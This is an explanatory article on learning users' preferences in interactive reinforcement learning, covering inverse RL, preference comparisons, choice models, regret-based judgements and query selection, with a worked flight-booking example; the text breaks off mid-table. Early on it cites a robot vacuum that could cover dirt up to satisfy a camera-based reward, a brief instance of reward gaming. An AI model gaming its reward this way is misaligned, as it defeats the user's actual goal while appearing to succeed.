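# Learning what a user prefers from their choices: preference elicitation in interactive reinforcement learning

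## The task and its background

Preference elicitation is the process of learning a person's preferences well enough to make decisions for them. In interactive reinforcement learning, a learning program, the *agent*, does this while serving a person, the *user*. The agent acts or asks a question, the user responds, and the agent revises its estimate of what the user wants.

An assistant books flights for a traveller. It hasn't been told what the traveller cares about and sees only which flights they pick. It offers two flights to the same city. Flight A costs €200 and takes nine hours with one stop. Flight B costs €320 and takes five hours nonstop. The traveller picks B, paying €120 more to save four hours, so an hour seems to be worth at least €30 to them.

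For the next trip, the assistant can book a flight based on its estimate or first ask the traveller to choose between another pair of flights. The traveller then accepts the booking, changes it or answers the question, which gives the assistant new evidence. The task is therefore a loop in which the assistant observes a choice, updates its estimate, and then asks or acts. The assistant can easily misread a choice. The traveller may mind the stop rather than the travel time, their employer may have been paying, or they may have selected the wrong flight by mistake.

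### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. The standard model is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines by six components. For a household robot clearing a table, a *state* describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot stands, which dishes remain and what is in its gripper. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as lifting a glass. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state (the glass usually ends up in the gripper and occasionally on the floor). A *reward function* gives each state and action a number, higher for what the user prefers. The other two components are a distribution over starting states and a discount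 factor γ between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. A *trajectory* is one run of states and actions, from the laden table to the empty one. The value of a trajectory, its return, is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

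$$R(\tau) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \gamma^h R(s_h, a_h)$$

Here τ is the trajectory, H is its number of steps, and s_h and a_h are the state and action at step h. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Booking flights fits the same model. The state holds the route, the date and the fares on offer, and the actions are to book A, to book B, or to wait a day and see whether prices change. A simple reward function for the traveller is minus the price, minus *w* euros for every hour of travel, where *w* is what an hour is worth to them. Flight A is better at *w* = 20, where it scores −380 and B scores −420, but B is better at *w* = 50, where A scores −650 and B scores −570. The two flights score the same at *w* = 30, which is how we got the estimate above. In this toy version, the assistant only needs to learn the traveller's *w*.

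Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that a designer writes the reward function, but designers are not very good at this. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no dirt, and so may cover the dirt up. Utility functions also vary widely from user to user even when everything else about the decision stays the same, as Boutilier (2002) points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*. When an assistant serves one particular person, such as the traveller, even a careful designer therefore could not write that person's *w* in advance.

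### Four lines of work

Methods for handling the missing reward function differ most clearly in what the user has to supply: answers to queries, demonstrations, running feedback, or comparisons of behaviour.

Preference elicitation in the narrow sense learns from a person's answers to questions, and it grew out of decision theory. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, list its two main assumptions. The person prefers at least some outcomes to others, and each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. In the classic question, the standard gamble, the traveller chooses between flight A for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the best flight on the list and a 30% chance of the worst. If the best flight has utility 1 and the worst has utility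 0, choosing A implies that its utility for the traveller is at least 0.7.

Boutilier modeled this kind of questioning as a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state and has to keep probabilities over it. The hidden state is the user's utility function. The agent can either ask a query or make a decision, such as booking a flight. A query incurs a penalty for the user's time and effort, and the answer may be mistaken. A decision ends the process and gives a reward equal to its value to this user. After each answer, the agent applies Bayes' rule to get its *posterior*, its updated probabilities over the possible utility functions. Boutilier credits Chajewska, Koller and Parr with the idea of refining a probability distribution over utilities question by question. He added the planning of questions as a sequence, since several answers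 together can change a decision that no single answer would.

Inverse reinforcement learning replaces answers with *demonstrations*, courses of action that the user carries out themselves. The traveller might give the assistant last year's bookings and let it work out what they were trying to achieve. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem of extracting the reward function behind observed, optimal behaviour. They found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that remains today. A *w* of 31 and a *w* of 500 both explain the choice of flight B. As Jordan Alexander notes in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), a reward function that is zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives.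 This is a sensible heuristic, but it isn't evidence about the user.

Later work made progress despite the ambiguity. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can perform close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, without recovering that function. This helps someone who wants a task done more than someone who wants to know what the user values. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept a probability distribution over reward functions instead of picking one, and identified preference elicitation as a case where the goal is to learn the reward function itself. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis then explicitly formulated inverse reinforcement learning as a preference elicitation problem. It still differs from earlier preference elicitation in two ways. The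 evidence is behaviour over time, whereas older user modelling used static choices, and the agent observes without asking questions.

In interactive reinforcement learning, the user responds while the agent is learning. The term now covers nearly any arrangement with a person in the loop, but a useful example is TAMER, by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone. A trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval, for instance by pressing a button. The agent fits a model that predicts the signal for each state and action, then takes the action with the highest predicted signal. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, explain that the agent does not add up future signals, as ordinary reinforcement learning would, because an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before judging it. In *TAMER*, the first paper on the method,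 Knox and Stone (2008) reported a Tetris agent that cleared more than 50 lines on average by its third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best agents learning on their own.

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons, in which the agent shows the user two pieces of behaviour and the user picks one. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. In inverse reinforcement learning the user produces the trajectories, whereas here, as Wirth and colleagues stress, the agent produces them and the user only judges. The agent can therefore get feedback on behaviour that the user would never have demonstrated.

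Designers must choose how much behaviour to show the user at once. Asking the traveller whether to accept a connection in Frankfurt requires them to foresee the rest of the trip. Comparing two complete itineraries is easier for them, but the agent must then work out which part of the preferred one made the difference. Wirth and colleagues consider whole trajectories the least demanding for the user. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for single states on the ground that one frame of a video game can be easier to judge than a full video, though its method accepts both.

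In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare clips of an agent's behaviour that lasted one to two seconds. People compared these clips nearly as fast as single states, and the clips helped the agent significantly more. The system used two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the estimated reward function, and ran three processes in parallel. In the first, the policy acted and learned from the estimated rewards. The second selected pairs of clips from that behaviour and sent them to a person. The third used supervised learning to fit the reward network to all the person's choices so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and each answer took them three to five seconds. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

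The people in those experiments were contractors who had read a sentence or two about the task. They reported which clip fitted a description, which is not quite the same as saying what they wanted for themselves. Researchers later applied the technique to language models, where it became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues credit it with a decisive role in steering those models toward human objectives.

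### Why infer a reward function at all

The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the user's recorded actions without first learning a reward function. This may be enough for a repetitive task.

An agent that copies a user's habits can choose badly when the options change. Suppose the traveller's next trip offers flight C, at €150 and six hours with a stop, or flight D, at €270 and four hours nonstop. An agent that has copied the habit "take the nonstop" books D, but one that has learned that *w* is 50 scores C at −450 and D at −470, so it books C. Ng and Russell had this in mind when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The traveller's habit depended on both their preferences and the flights available at the time, and only the preferences carry over to a new list of flights.

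But transfer depends on the reward function containing the right features. If the traveller objected to the stop rather than to the travel time, the agent that copies past choices gets the new trip right, while the agent that learned a price per hour gets it wrong.

The other argument for learning a reward function is that the agent can then do better than the person it learned from. Suppose the traveller picks the flight they prefer only eight times in ten. An agent that copies the traveller's choices will copy the mistakes too, but one that treats the mistakes as noise around a stable preference can estimate that preference and choose the better flight every time. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested this by modelling a demonstrator who usually but not always takes the best action. They obtained policies that easily outperformed the demonstrator's, as measured by the demonstrator's own reward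 function.

The two surveys are more doubtful about this. Wirth and colleagues hold that inverse reinforcement learning cannot improve on the demonstrations because it never gets feedback on anything new, and Kaufmann and colleagues say that it "struggles to outperform the demonstrator". Wirth and colleagues' claim looks too strong, given the 2011 result. But that result depends on the demonstrator's mistakes being random, and on worse mistakes being rarer. If the traveller always overlooks baggage fees, the agent will infer that they don't mind paying them.

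Comparisons offer a way round this, because the user only has to recognise good behaviour. No human can demonstrate a backflip in a simulated robot's body, and there was no obvious formula for one either. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. A traveller who books the first tolerable flight because searching is tedious may well want an assistant that searches properly.

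Learning from comparisons does not require a reward function. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to train the policy directly to give the preferred trajectory a higher probability than the rejected one, and Kaufmann and colleagues report renewed interest in such direct methods, especially for language models. These methods do not produce a separate estimate of the user's preferences that can be tested on its own.

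### What an elicitation procedure has to settle

Whatever kind of feedback the user gives, the designer has to decide what counts as a choice. Inverse reinforcement learning can treat a demonstrated trajectory as preferred to every other trajectory, which is a lot to infer from one booking. If a traveller never saw a €260 nonstop flight because it was on the second page of results, an agent that counts it as rejected will wrongly learn that they prefer to pay more. So the *choice set*, the options the user is assumed to have chosen from, matters as much as the choice. The designer also has to decide how to handle missing feedback. The TAMER agent learns nothing from the absence of a signal, because the trainer may have stopped watching. Christiano and colleagues let people say that they could not compare two clips, and excluded those pairs from the data.

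The procedure also needs an assumption about what can change from one choice to the next. In Boutilier's model, the user's utility function stays fixed while the agent asks about it. This is reasonable for one booking but much less so for a year of bookings, where the traveller sometimes pays and sometimes bills an employer, and choosing flight B means different things in the two cases.

Deciding what to ask is closely linked to deciding when to stop asking and act, because an answer is useful only if it could change what the agent does. Suppose the traveller's choice of B was sincere and *w* is above 30. If the next pair of flights breaks even at €20 an hour, the agent can book the faster one without asking. Flights C and D break even at €60 an hour, so the evidence so far does not show which one the traveller would prefer. Even then, a question may not be worth asking. If *w* is equally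 likely to be 50 or 80, booking D without asking is a mistake half the time, and the mistake costs the traveller the equivalent of €20. The average loss is €10, so the agent should not ask a traveller who would pay more than that to avoid the question.

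## Turning a choice into an estimate of preference

The assistant's estimate that an hour is worth at least €30 to the traveller holds only if the traveller made no mistake in choosing. People misread fares, or get tired of comparing and take something good enough. An agent that treats each choice as proof will eventually rule out the user's real preferences. The agent needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how likely each choice is under a given reward function. It can then count a choice as evidence for some reward functions and against others without eliminating any.

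### Reward-rational choice

One choice model covers much of the feedback that people give to machines, from answering a question to grabbing a robot's arm, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed. They treat each piece of behaviour as a choice that is approximately rational for the user's reward function. To interpret it, the agent needs the choice set and a mapping from each option to some behaviour of its own. The mapping is there because a reward function scores the agent's behaviour, while people often respond with something else, such as a sentence or a push. The probability that the user picks option *c* from the choice set *C* is then

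$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c')))}$$

Here *r* is the reward function, ψ(*c*) is the behaviour that option *c* stands for, and β is the *rationality coefficient*, which sets how reliably the user picks the best option. The denominator sums the same quantity over the whole choice set so that the probabilities sum to one. For a given β, the probabilities depend only on differences in reward. If one option scores 0.5 more than another and β is 4, the user is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely to pick it, regardless of the other options.

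For a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories on the screen, and each option represents only the trajectory shown. For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the user could have carried out. The user never sees this set, but the agent treats the demonstration as if the user had searched the set and found a trajectory close to the best.

A physical correction is harder to interpret. Suppose a user pushes a robot arm aside while it is moving. The choice set is every change in the arm's position that the user could have made with a push. Because a push isn't a trajectory, the agent converts it into one by smoothly bending its planned motion to pass through the new position, keeping the same start and end. It then infers that the user prefers the bent motion to those that other pushes would have produced.

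A user who can switch the agent off is choosing between two trajectories. Doing nothing lets the agent complete the trajectory it was on, while pressing the switch makes it stand still from that moment. When the user presses the switch, the agent can therefore infer that standing still is probably better than what it was about to do.

The choice set limits what the agent can learn. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug, where the reward depends on walking on the rug, dirtying the rug and reaching a goal. If the user prefers a route around the rug to one over it, the agent learns something about the rug but nothing about the goal, because both routes reach the goal. If the user instead demonstrates the route around the rug, the agent also learns that the goal matters, because the user could have demonstrated routes that never reach it.

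The same reasoning applies to spoken instructions. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but a user who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The agent can infer this only if it considers what else the user could have said. Praise and blame work similarly, because people judge a robot against what they expected of it. The agent can therefore treat a punishment as a choice of the expected behaviour over the actual one.

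In a comparison, the agent chooses which options to show, so the choice set is known. For most other feedback, the agent has to guess the choice set, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead it to learn a worse reward function, as with the €260 flight that the traveller never saw.

### One choice and three types of traveller

Suppose the assistant shows the traveller three flights. It scores each one from 0 to 1 for cheapness and for shortness. It considers three types of traveller: a price-minded one who cares only about cheapness (weights 1 and 0), a time-minded one who cares only about shortness (weights 0 and 1), and a balanced one who cares equally about both (weights 0.5 and 0.5). The reward of a flight is the weighted sum of its two scores.

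| Flight | Cheapness | Shortness | Reward if price-minded | Reward if time-minded | Reward if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At the start, the assistant gives each type a probability of one third. The traveller picks Flight 2.

The assistant first calculates how likely each type of traveller was to pick Flight 2. For a time-minded traveller with β = 4, it multiplies each flight's reward by 4 and exponentiates the result, which gives exp(0.8) = 2.23, exp(3.6) = 36.60 and exp(2.0) = 7.39. These add up to 46.21, so a time-minded traveller picks Flight 2 with probability 36.60 / 46.21 = 0.792. The same calculation gives 3.32 / 50.94 = 0.065 for a price-minded traveller and 11.02 / 29.07 = 0.379 for a balanced one.

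Bayes' rule then turns these figures into probabilities of the types:

$$P(\text{type} \mid \text{pick}) = \frac{P(\text{pick} \mid \text{type}) \, P(\text{type})}{\sum_{\text{types}} P(\text{pick} \mid \text{type}) \, P(\text{type})}$$

The three starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the assistant only has to divide each figure by the sum of all three, 1.236. The posterior is about 0.05 for price-minded, 0.64 for time-minded and 0.31 for balanced. One pick has nearly ruled out the price-minded type. It has lowered the probability of the balanced type much less, since Flight 2 is also the best flight for that type, though only by 0.05.

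The posterior depends heavily on β:

| β | Price-minded | Time-minded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| infinite | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With β = 0 the traveller picks at random and the assistant learns nothing. With β = 1 it learns a little, and with β = 4 quite a lot. As β rises further, the probability of the time-minded type falls again. A traveller who never makes mistakes picks Flight 2 whether they prefer it strongly or only slightly, so the assistant can infer the order of their preferences from that choice but not the strength. The assistant can learn about strength only because people with weak preferences choose less consistently. With infinite β, the choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option must score at least as high as every other. Jeon and colleagues note that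 early work on inverse reinforcement learning took this form.

They also give a reason for using an exponential. Suppose the user settles for something good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, and so falls short of the best option by some average amount. Many patterns of choice have the same average shortfall. Of these, the exponential has the highest entropy, which means it adds no further assumptions about how the user errs. Each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger shortfall gives a lower β. On these three flights, a time-minded traveller with β = 4 gives up 0.10 of reward on average, compared with 0.28 at β = 1 and 0.37 when picking at random. The entropy argument makes the exponential a reasonable default when the agent knows nothing else about the user's mistakes, but it isn't evidence that people really err this way.

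β also does not purely measure how careful somebody is, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A β of 4 is modest when rewards run from 0 to 1. If the rewards were in euros, a traveller with β = 4 would pass up a one-euro saving less than twice in a hundred choices. An agent that sets β too high or too low will infer too much or too little from each choice.

The agent combines several choices by multiplying their probabilities, assuming the choices are independent given the reward function. If the traveller picks Flight 2 from the same list again, the probability of the time-minded type rises from 0.64 to 0.81. The agent can also combine different kinds of choices. Jeon and colleagues point out that a robot could combine a demonstration during training with a later correction and a press of the off switch, using a separate β for each.

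### From single choices to sequences

A flight booking is over after one choice, but most behaviour consists of steps that make sense only because of what follows. Suppose the traveller books a trip leg by leg. The first leg costs €60 to Frankfurt or €110 to Munich, and the onward flight costs €200 from Frankfurt or €90 from Munich. If the traveller books the leg to Munich, an assistant that looked only at this step would conclude that they don't mind paying €50 extra, even though the whole trip is €60 cheaper through Munich.

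So the agent has to judge an action by its long-run value, written *Q*\*(*s*, *a*): the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put this value into the exponential formula in place of the immediate reward:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\eta \, Q^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\eta \, Q^*(s,a'))}$$

This rule is called a softmax policy, and η plays the same role as β. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of these probabilities over its steps, times the probability that the environment responded as it did. This last probability is the same under every reward function, so it cancels out of Bayes' rule.

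The agent can calculate the posterior directly when there are only three types of traveller, but not when every state and action has its own unknown reward, so Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis approximate it by sampling. Their basic sampler draws a candidate reward function and a candidate η, computes the softmax policy that follows from them, and calculates how probable the observed demonstration is under that policy. The sampler always moves to a new candidate that makes the demonstration more probable than the current one does, and it moves to a worse candidate only some of the time, less often the worse it is. Over a long run, the candidates it visits approximate the posterior. The agent estimates the demonstrator's reliability together with their preferences, so nobody has to fix η in advance. A second sampler also estimates the rewards that the demonstrator received at each step.

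They tested both samplers on randomly generated abstract decision problems and mazes. The decision problems had four actions, each leading to roughly a quarter of the states. In the mazes, a move succeeded 70% of the time and otherwise sent the demonstrator to a random neighbouring square. Simulated demonstrators produced the behaviour, and 10,000 samples per run were enough for either sampler. The agent then always took the action that looked best under its estimated reward function. They measured how much return this policy lost compared with the best possible policy, according to the demonstrator's own reward function, and averaged the loss over 100 runs.

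The basic sampler produced the gain mentioned earlier, and it beat the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was already close to optimal. The second sampler beat the demonstrator less consistently. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average, and were often significantly worse. These were Ng and Russell's method, Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, and a game-theoretic method by Umar Syed and Robert Schapire. The game-theoretic method stayed close to the demonstrator's performance but never exceeded it.

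The comparison favours the new samplers, though, because the simulated demonstrators followed the exact model that the samplers assume, a softmax policy over long-run values, whereas Ng and Russell's method assumes optimal behaviour. The experiment also doesn't show that the softmax is the right model of people, since no people took part.

### A full posterior or a single best fit

Estimating a full posterior takes a lot of computation because the sampler must solve the decision problem again, to find the long-run values, for each new reward function it tries. This is practical in a small maze but not for a robot with a camera. Many methods therefore search for the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Christiano and colleagues' reward network, for instance, learned from its comparisons roughly this way.

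Keeping only the best-fitting type can lead the agent to a choice with a lower expected reward. After the traveller picks Flight 2 at β = 4, the best-fitting type is time-minded. Suppose the next trip offers a cheap flight scoring 0.9 for cheapness and 0.6 for shortness, and an expensive one scoring 0.1 and 0.7. An agent that has settled on the time-minded type books the expensive flight, for a gain of 0.1. An agent that weighs all three types by their posterior probabilities expects a reward of 0.66 from the cheap flight and 0.58 from the expensive one, so it books the cheap flight. The traveller is probably time-minded, but in that case the cheap flight loses only 0.1. The posterior also shows how unsure the agent is, which it needs to decide whether to ask another question.

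Maximum-entropy methods, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, also produce a single fit, but they start from the average features of the demonstrated behaviour. If the traveller's past flights average 0.4 for cheapness and 0.8 for shortness, the method finds the pattern of choice with the highest entropy among all those with the same averages. That pattern again has the exponential form, and its weights serve as the estimate of the traveller's reward function. Jeon and colleagues' argument for the exponential is similar, but it fixes how far the user falls short of the best option instead of the average features of the user's behaviour.

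Unlike Ng and Russell's method, the maximum-entropy approach leaves some probability on every action. But it has no prior and returns only one set of weights, so its estimate can be badly wrong when there is little data. After the traveller picks Flight 2 once, the averages to match are exactly 0.3 and 0.9, and the model can match them only by putting all its probability on Flight 2. The fitted weights therefore grow without limit, as if one choice had shown that the traveller would never pick anything else. Designers can prevent this by penalising large weights, which amounts to adding a prior.

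Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis point out that a later version of Ziebart's method keeps the agent's policy close to the demonstrator's. The agent is then almost certain to do neither much worse nor much better than the demonstrator. This is useful if the demonstrator is an expert, but it holds the agent back if the demonstrator often chooses badly, as when a traveller keeps booking the wrong flight.

### Summed reward or regret

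It is fairly clear what the traveller is comparing when they choose between two complete flights, but less clear what people were comparing in Christiano and colleagues' short clips, which came from the middle of longer runs. People could judge a clip by what happened in it or by what it was likely to lead to, and these judgments can differ.

The standard model adds up the rewards inside each clip, or *segment*, and puts the two sums, known as partial returns, into the exponential formula. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued that this describes people's choices poorly. In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall and the segment ends just before the crash. In another segment, a car escapes a crash that looked certain and only scrapes the wall. The scrape is the only event in either segment with a negative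 reward, so a user who summed rewards would prefer the segment in which the car is about to crash.

They proposed that people judge segments by *regret*, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available ones:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

*V*\*(*s*) is the best expected return available from state *s*, so each term is what the user or agent threw away by taking that action. A segment made up entirely of optimal actions has zero regret. If nothing in the environment is random, the formula simplifies to

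$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \right)$$

which includes the summed reward but also takes account of where the segment begins and ends. The probability of preferring a segment is then the exponential formula applied to minus its regret. If two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, regret and summed reward give the same answer. This is why the dispute doesn't affect the traveller's choice among Flights 1, 2 and 3. It would matter if the assistant asked about half a trip, say two first legs that cost the same and take equally long, where one ends with a quick connection and the other with a night at the airport.

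The two models also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high summed reward but also positive regret, because buying the ticket was a bad decision whatever the result. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can answer according to either model, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

#### What an agent could learn from each kind of answer

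Which kind of answer would be more useful is a separate question from which kind people actually give. Knox and colleagues proved that an agent with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments can always recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the user's if the user answers by regret. It sometimes can't if the user answers by summed reward.

One of their counterexamples has a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a user who sums rewards and never makes mistakes will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, so the agent cannot learn from any number of comparisons whether to gamble. The traveller with infinite β presented the same problem, because answers without error show the order of the rewards but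 not their size. A user who judges by regret would prefer the gamble, whether won or lost, when the prize is 11, and the safe action when it is 9.

The estimate can also fail when the answers are noisy. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the sums of two equally long segments by the same amount, so it doesn't change any choice probability. But it can reverse the task. If the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, the agent tries to get there quickly. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, and the agent then avoids the goal for as long as it can. A designer can't tell from these comparisons which reward function is right, and has to rule one out by other means.

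#### What people do

To gather evidence about people, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earns 50 for reaching its destination, loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and pays for each move. They taught participants these values as dollar amounts, then asked them to compare pairs of short segments from the game. After excluding people who misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants.

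The regret model predicted these answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicts individual answers well. A more direct test used pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward. The participants' choices still depended on where the segments began and ended, which the summed-reward model cannot explain.

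The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. The regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with between about 18 and 90 comparisons, while both models always did so with roughly 180 or more. An assistant that serves one traveller will usually have this little data, so the regret model's advantage matters. However, the participants knew the rules of the game and could see the whole map. The regret model relies on users being able to recognise good decisions, and its inventors accept that this becomes less true as users know less about the task.

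*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the agent assumes that they sum rewards. The agent learns an estimate of the *optimal advantage*, *Q*\* − *V*\*, which is regret with the sign reversed, and treats it as the reward function. This error is less harmful than it sounds because an agent that maximises the advantage still arrives at an equivalent optimal policy, as *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes.

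The mistake is more serious in preference elicitation, because an advantage depends on the environment as well as on the user. The leg to Munich has a high advantage because the onward flight is cheap. An agent that has stored this advantage as a liking for Munich will keep sending the traveller there even if the airline raises that fare.

#### Whose beliefs count

The regret model also has a weakness, because *V*\* and *Q*\* describe the world as it is and the user may be wrong about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a robot to reach a treasure and prefers to see it go left, wrongly believing that it can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right. An agent that knows the real layout and assumes the user does too will conclude that there is something valuable on the left. Such situations are likely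 to be common, since people often want an assistant because it knows more than they do.

They propose scoring a segment by its summed reward plus the future return that the user expects from its final state, whether or not the user is right. The agent fits both parts to the choices and keeps only the reward. Under two assumptions about how the user's judgements of segments relate to their preferences over complete futures, they prove that this reward function expresses what the user wants. The method also works for users who judge segments by summed reward alone, since the expected future part can be zero. But the proof covers preferences over all possible segments, and a real agent will have to separate what the user wants from what the user expects using only a handful of answers.

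A user's choice can also depend on how well they expect the agent to perform. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver and much worse for a clumsy one. In the paper's experiment, changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities changed their preferences by a statistically significant amount. Two users with identical reward functions could therefore give opposite answers, and a user who overestimates the agent could teach it to take the cliff road.

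Researchers have not settled on one model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates human answers from the change in expected return over a trajectory, arguing that summed reward doesn't match human judgements. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the regret view to language models. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise that requires the user to understand only the consequences of the policy they are judging, not those of the best possible policy. The summed-reward model is still widely used, partly because it is much easier to fit. An agent using the regret model has to keep re-estimating optimal values as its reward estimate changes.

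If people can answer in more than one way, a designer could try to change their answers to suit the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with the delivery game. Showing participants each segment's summed reward or regret moved their answers toward whichever number they saw, with about 40 people in each group. This shows only that people can be influenced, since a real designer doesn't know the user's rewards and so can't show these numbers. Teaching people to calculate one of the two numbers themselves also had a clear effect, with ten people in each group. Only the training in summed reward carried over to a different game, possibly because calculating regret had tired people out.

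The easiest change was to reword the question. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced answers that fitted summed reward significantly better. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved answers toward regret, but not significantly. These results are weak because each group had only nine people, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect as small. Still, agents that learned from answers to either reworded question reached near-optimal driving more often.

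## Choosing what to ask and when to stop

An assistant that only watches has to wait for the traveller to book a trip, and it then learns from whatever flights the airlines offered. If one flight is both the cheapest and the fastest, all three types of traveller will probably pick it, and the assistant will learn almost nothing from the booking. Some preferences never show up in a user's choices. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, give the example of electricity that gets cheaper at night. A sleeping user can't adjust the heating to the new price, so their past behaviour doesn't show what they would have wanted.

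Asking avoids the wait, but each answer carries little information. A choice between two options gives at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a demonstration shows the user's action in every state it passes through, while a comparison shows only that one whole trajectory is better than another. The agent therefore has to choose its questions carefully. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so agents usually pick the best single question, update on the answer, and pick again.

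### How much a question can teach

The "best" question can be the one expected to reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user most. The standard measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is −Σ *p* log₂ *p* bits when the possible types of user have probabilities *p*. It is zero when the agent is certain of the type and highest when all types are equally likely. The assistant began with three equally likely types of traveller, so the entropy was 1.58 bits. After the traveller picked Flight 2, with β = 4, it fell to 1.16 bits.

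The *expected information gain* of a question is the average drop in entropy over the possible answers. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use an equivalent form that is easier to calculate and to interpret:

$$\text{IG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \sum_{r} P(r) \, H(y \mid q, r)$$

Here *q* is the question, *y* is the answer and *r* is a possible reward function. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the user's reward function, averaged over the posterior. A good question has an answer that the agent can't predict but the user can give with confidence.

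Suppose the assistant can ask one of two questions, each a choice between two flights. The first compares a flight scoring 0.9 for cheapness and 0.2 for shortness with one scoring 0.3 and 0.9. The second compares a flight scoring 0.8 and 0.4 with one scoring 0.1 and 0.6. In both questions, the first flight is cheaper and the second is faster.

The assistant first works out how likely each type of traveller is to pick the cheaper flight. In query one, a time-minded traveller gets a reward of 0.2 from the cheaper flight and 0.9 from the faster one. With β = 4, they pick the cheaper flight with probability exp(0.8) / (exp(0.8) + exp(3.6)) = 0.057. The entropy of that answer is −0.057 log₂ 0.057 − 0.943 log₂ 0.943, or 0.32 bits. The same steps for the other types give:

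| Type | Posterior | Query one: picks cheaper | Entropy | Query two: picks cheaper | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
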